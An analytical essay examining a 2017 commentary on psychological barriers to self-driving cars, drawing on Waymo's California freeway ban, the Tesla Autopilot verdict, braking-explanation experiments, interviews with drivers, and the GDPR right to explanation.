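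But the cars save lives only if people use them, and few of the 2021 respondents would have ridden in one that was 10% safer. Shariff and colleagues also feared that many early crashes would make people reluctant to use the cars, and that this would be hard to reverse. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars do half of its driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 2,000 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer would save 15,000. If a backlash against the 10% safer cars delayed the 75% safer ones by a year, it would cancel out more than seven years of the early cars' benefits. RAND's argument is therefore weaker if early crashes deter many people, as the 2018 polls suggest they can.

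### Second thoughts about promising safety

In 2017, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan wanted companies to emphasise that their cars were safer than human drivers. By 2021 they doubted this was wise. Advocates often promised that the cars would prevent at least 90% of road deaths, a figure based on the 94% of fatal crashes in which human error was the immediate cause. Shariff and colleagues objected that "human error" is a loose category, that some of those crashes would have happened anyway, and that self-driving cars may crash in new ways.

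They also thought a company would struggle to prove any such promise. An earlier RAND report had estimated that proof would take billions of miles of driving, more than test cars could cover, so it would come only after the public had accepted the cars. Robotaxis have partly solved this problem, because a company can accumulate miles with its own fleet and a minority of willing passengers. There is now enough driving to compare injuries, but hardly enough to compare deaths.

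Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan's most distinctive worry is betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. They cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff. In one, people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, although the second was safer overall. If companies sell self-driving cars mainly as a safety device, each death may seem like a betrayal.

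Shariff and colleagues suggest promoting self-driving cars by talking more about convenience. An American driver's lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 572, and most people think their own risk is lower, whereas nearly every commuter knows what it is like to lose almost an hour a day to driving. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it. They asked people how safe a car must be and did not compare advertising messages. Convenience also doesn't help pedestrians, so promoting it may do little to make the cars more acceptable to people who don't ride in them.

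### California's freeway order

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, providing a real case for examining the political route. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of that car to slow it down.

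California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its order on 11 November. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem before it can return to the freeways.

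The company had already tried to do so once. After similar incidents on 18 May, it stopped freeway rides, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. One passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and that he "felt utterly helpless". Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported that the cars returned around the end of July with updated software. The three cars at Burlingame drove into the closure about three months later.

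Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and Potter quotes it as calling them "largely isolated incidents". It nevertheless also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It continued its service on ordinary streets, with more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo's crash record is very good. The company compares its crashes over about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which readers can use to work out the approximate totals.

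| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but insurance claims are consistent with them. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab cautions that the software keeps changing, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to the current cars' safety.

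Waymo's comparison with human drivers has a more serious limitation when applied to the freeway order. When its safety page covered driving up to December 2025, Waymo stated that its human benchmarks were for surface streets, not freeways. A car can be excellent at junctions, where human drivers have many crashes, and still mishandle a line of cones at freeway speed.

The absence of injuries is also weak reassurance. The recall report and the Burlingame incident together cover at least 16 incursions. Even if each had a one in ten chance of injuring someone, there would be a nearly one in five chance that none of the 16 did. Road workers, who never chose to ride in the car, would bear most of that risk.

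On this evidence the order looks proportionate. It covers only the roads where the fault appeared, it followed a failed correction, and it ends when Waymo shows that a new correction works. The video may have added to the pressure, as the availability heuristic would predict, but the department's main reason was the repeated incursions. The order will lead some passengers to travel with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are on streets, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The charge of overreaction would be much stronger if the department kept the restriction after Waymo had fixed the fault.

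The episode also complicates the advice to present the cars as still being perfected. Reimer broadly agrees with that advice, telling Sataua that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limits and that "under-promising and over-delivering always wins". But announcing an improvement is a promise, and when the same fault returns, the public has reason to doubt the next announcement.

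### Blame in court

The third route is through juries, which Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan expected to overreact. An experiment they later published with Edmond Awad and others suggests the opposite, at least when a human shares control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants crashes in which a car with two "drivers", one of them sometimes a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues therefore feared that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that safety standards might have to come from legislation.

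A verdict against Tesla fits the finding on blame but not the prediction of leniency. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ruled on a 2019 Florida crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

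The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla oversold what Autopilot could do. If that persuaded the jury, the size of the award reflects overpromising more than algorithm aversion. One verdict is not enough to show how juries generally behave, and both the Tesla trial and the experiment's shared-control cases involved cars with a human driver. A robotaxi has no driver to take most of the blame, so a jury may be much harder on the company.

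## Opaque decisions: what people need to know about the car, and who answers for it

Passengers in a self-driving car can see what it does but not why, and Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that people won't trust what they cannot predict. Passengers will also get a lopsided view of how well the car drives. Shariff and colleagues compare this with the reputation of the CIA, whose failures become famous while its successes stay secret. A passenger will remember the car stopping in the middle of a junction, but won't notice it slowing slightly because a child is standing between two parked vans.

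The comparison fits news coverage better than personal experience. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles. Someone who travels 10,000 miles a year in it will see about one mistake and hundreds of uneventful journeys, so they may think the car is nearly faultless and trust it too much. But 100,000 such cars would make about 100,000 mistakes a year, and journalists can report the worst, so people who only read about the cars may trust them too little.

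### Why full transparency would not help

Shariff and colleagues do not ask manufacturers to reveal everything, partly because manufacturers may be unable to. Self-driving software relies on machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large number of internal values until its output fits the examples it learns from. Engineers can read every value, but no single value amounts to a rule such as "brake for a pushchair", so even they may not know why the car braked on a particular occasion. A complete account, if engineers had one, would overwhelm passengers with detail they could not understand. Designers of web browsers and other everyday software instead hide how it works behind a simple screen.

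Companies also keep their software secret. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) follows the researcher Jenna Burrell in attributing opacity to corporate secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge and the nature of machine learning. The commentary doesn't discuss secrecy, although secrecy is the only one of these causes that a company could choose to remove.

Shariff and colleagues think passengers need enough of the right information to form a mental model of the car. Someone who knows that the car slows down whenever something blocks its view won't be alarmed when it creeps past a parked lorry, even without knowing how the software recognises lorries. Most research on such models concerned factories, homes and software. Shariff and colleagues doubted that all of it would apply to cars, so they called for new studies.

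### The braking experiment

Their evidence that too much transparency makes people anxious comes from *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). At Stanford, 64 university students drove a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang along a 12-kilometre course. The car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared, and the students did the rest of the driving. One group heard no explanation. The others heard a voice announce what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

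Students who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, which Koo and colleagues treat as a measure of trust. Those who heard both parts of the message felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. But they drove best, crossing the edge of the road about once on average, compared with nearly three times for students who heard only that the car was braking. Koo and colleagues concluded that drivers need both parts in dangerous situations, even if they dislike hearing them. The commentary mentions the anxiety but leaves out the safer driving.

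The results are less reliable than they look. The printed averages for students' feelings make sense only if a higher number means worse feelings, but the paper states the opposite. The paper also gives the probability of getting such a result by chance as less than 0.1%, but its test statistic implies about 2%. The messages made a significant difference on only one of six driving measures, crossing the road edge.

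The experiment is also a poor guide to how passengers would react. Koo and colleagues think the longer message caused anxiety because students had to take in two things at once while driving, whereas a robotaxi passenger has nothing else to do. A seven-word sentence is also far from the "deluge of information" that the commentary warns about.

The success of "Obstacle ahead" is more useful, because the message describes the road, not the algorithm. A car can tell its passengers what it has detected even if nobody can trace how its software then reached a decision. The opacity of machine learning may therefore be a smaller barrier to comfort than the commentary suggests, provided the car names what actually made it brake.

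University of Michigan Robotics' *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes an experiment in which an automated car met hazards such as a swerving vehicle. The car either explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation or asked for permission to act. Explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted, although the researchers had expected more information to produce more trust.

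### The theories drivers invent

When people aren't told why a car does something, they make up their own explanations. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of whom had Teslas. One thought his car stopped in busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had crossed Montana and North Dakota, thought his car needed regular input from other traffic and stopped working without it. A third concluded that his car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone".

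Such theories can help even when they are technically wrong, because drivers can use them to decide where to take over. Perry and Ammari warn that the theories can also lead to misplaced trust. The owners struggled most to explain "phantom braking", when the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One woman suspected the shadows of overpasses, but another driver said he had no idea what triggered it.

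A better explanation would not have solved every problem. One man chose his car's gentlest mode for his wife's comfort, but felt seasick because the car didn't slow down on curved motorway ramps. He had motion sickness rather than fear, so his case isn't evidence against using mental models to reduce fear. Perry and Ammari argue that understanding the car better would not have helped him, and that he could end the discomfort only by taking over. A robotaxi passenger can't take the wheel, so the company would have to change how the car drives.

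The interviews also show an imbalance of information that the commentary did not consider. None of the owners knew whether other drivers had experienced the same faults in similar places, while the manufacturer could presumably see patterns across its whole fleet. Only one owner could get her car's data logs, because she lived in California, where privacy law entitled her to them. Shariff and colleagues worried that people would notice failures and miss successes, but these owners were also missing most of the failures.

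### Too much trust

People who trust a car beyond its ability stop watching when they should watch, as the driver in the 2019 Florida crash did when he reached for his phone. Similarly, Koo and colleagues suspected that hearing only "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job.

One of Perry and Ammari's drivers shows how hard it is to trust a car the right amount. On the motorway, he said, you could "sing and dance and eat dinner" as long as you held the wheel and watched the road. Elsewhere he was so ready to grab the wheel that he found driving exhausting. He also said the car handed back control at sharp bends on country roads, when a relaxed driver is least prepared to take over.

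Robotaxi passengers don't have to supervise anything, so excessive trust is less dangerous for them. But they could still choose a company whose cars are unsafe, and a pedestrian could step in front of a car assuming it always stops. A good mental model of the car has to include its weaknesses, and learning about them will sometimes make people trust it less.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan want companies to admit that their cars are imperfect. But they also ask researchers for information that promotes predictability, trust and comfort together, and these goals can conflict. An explanation fails if it makes passengers comfortable with a bad car. Researchers would do better to test whether people can predict when the car will make a mistake.

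### Pedestrians and other drivers

People outside the car also need a mental model of it. Road users now interpret drivers' indicators, horns and gestures, and make assumptions about why a driver is slowing down or moving over. A pedestrian may wait for a driver to nod before crossing, but a robotaxi has no driver. Shariff and colleagues concluded that everyone on the road would have to adjust, and that research into what people find crucial and comforting would make the transition less alarming.

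A lit message on the front of the car could replace the driver's nod. But "safe to cross" would be a risky message, because a cyclist or the driver in the next lane might not stop. A message that the car is stopping would be less risky, because it describes only what the car itself is doing. Slowing down early and obviously might work as well as either message, since pedestrians already know what that means.

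Three years after the commentary, Bonnefon chaired a group of 14 experts who advised the European Commission on the ethics of self-driving cars. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), puts more of the burden on the cars, recommending that they adapt to pedestrians and cyclists "instead of expecting these users to adapt" to new dangers. Pedestrians will still have to learn something about how the cars behave, but the recommendation seems fairer, because they gain little from a car they aren't riding in and never agreed to study it.

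### Is there a right to an explanation?

To show why understanding matters, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan write that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had recently established a citizen's right to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm and to challenge it. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the quoted words appear in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble. The recital concerns automated decisions that evaluate a person and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application or recruitment without human involvement.

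A few months before the commentary appeared, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR created no such right. The right appears only in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a rule. The binding provision, Article 22(3), gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, but omits explanation. The omission looks deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation, which the final text moved to the preamble.

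Wachter and colleagues accepted that other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". They read this as requiring a company to describe in general how its system works, which it can do before making any decision, but not to explain why it turned down a particular person. If they are right, the commentary was wrong to treat guidance as law.

In February 2025 the EU's highest court took a broader view, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. It suggested telling her how much the result would have changed with different data.

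CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, describes the outcome as a "genuine right to an explanation". Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes more cautiously that the ruling "arguably confirmed" the right. The court based this right on Article 15, which gives people access to information about how their data is used. The commentary was therefore closer to the law than its critics would have accepted in 2017, though it relied on the wrong passage.

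The judges also agreed with the commentary about full transparency, holding that a company does not explain a decision just by handing over its algorithm. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This requirement limits secrecy but doesn't make machine learning easier to interpret. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how far black-box algorithms will make compliance harder.

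The ruling probably does little for passengers. Braking for a cardboard box doesn't involve an evaluation of the passenger, who therefore has no obvious right under the GDPR to know why the car braked. Someone injured by the car could point to a serious effect, and perhaps to camera footage of themselves, but would still have to show that the car had made the kind of decision the GDPR covers. Rules written for road vehicles would be a better basis for a duty to explain a crash.

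### A new social contract

Shariff and colleagues end by calling for such rules as part of a new social contract. They note that societies have spent a century developing the laws, norms and penalties that keep ordinary traffic tolerable, and they expected self-driving cars to transform the roads much faster. They say the contract should settle who is responsible for different kinds of accident, how monitoring and enforcement will work, and how everyone involved can learn to trust one another, but they don't propose answers to these questions.

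The 2020 expert report offers some answers in 20 recommendations to companies, policymakers and researchers. It distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. If a robotaxi hits a road worker because nobody updated its map after a lane closed, people will want to know whose job the update was, who must explain what happened, who deserves blame and who pays the victim. The answers may differ, and Bonnefon and colleagues want the obligations set out in advance so that each person and organisation knows its own. They suggest that victims might receive compensation without anyone having to prove fault. They also warn against scapegoating, which is a danger because people tend to blame a human more than the machine when both make mistakes.

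On monitoring, the experts recommend an agreed baseline for comparing self-driving cars with ordinary ones, continuous safety checks, audits of the algorithms and open access to data on crashes and near-crashes. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers partly meets these recommendations, but the company does the calculation itself. The recommendations are weaker on enforcement. They include forums in which companies must justify how their cars behave, but set no penalties and have no legal force.

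In the 2017 paper, opacity was mainly an obstacle to passengers' comfort, and the remedy was research. The 2020 expert report instead presents explanation as a duty that companies owe to the public, whether or not it makes anyone more willing to ride. Wachter, a leading sceptic about the existing legal right, was one of the experts who recommended this broader duty.

### Barriers or reasons

A more basic objection is that the commentary starts from the wrong question. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, criticise the assumption that people who learn about self-driving cars will accept and then adopt them. They argue that this model treats people as users rather than citizens. It also favours research that studies the public as a "barrier" to adoption, according to the excerpt in ScioWire's *Rejecting acceptance*. The commentary's focus on psychological roadblocks makes it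 easy to place in that tradition.

Citizens can have doubts about self-driving cars that facts about crash rates would not resolve. In *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, Stilgoe discusses a large public dialogue that the British government commissioned to hear people's hopes, concerns and questions. He warns that poor governance could bring more congestion, less liveable cities and new dangers, and points out that developers are using public roads as laboratories. A person who took part in the dialogue could still oppose the cars without having misunderstood anything.

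Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan could reply that some doubts are mistakes, and that these mistakes lead to deaths. If people reject a safer car because they remember one vivid crash, correcting the error respects them as citizens, since they can't weigh a risk properly if they misjudge its size. The interests of people who would die during a delay matter too. They could add that a social contract needs the public's agreement, and that the expert group led by Bonnefon recommended equipping people to question self-driving cars and to refrain from using them.

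This is a good reply when people fear a risk that researchers have measured. It does not address objections about jobs, congestion or who bears the danger, and in 2017 there was little evidence for telling mistaken fears from sensible ones. The commentary does not propose asking people what they object to and changing the plan if they are right.
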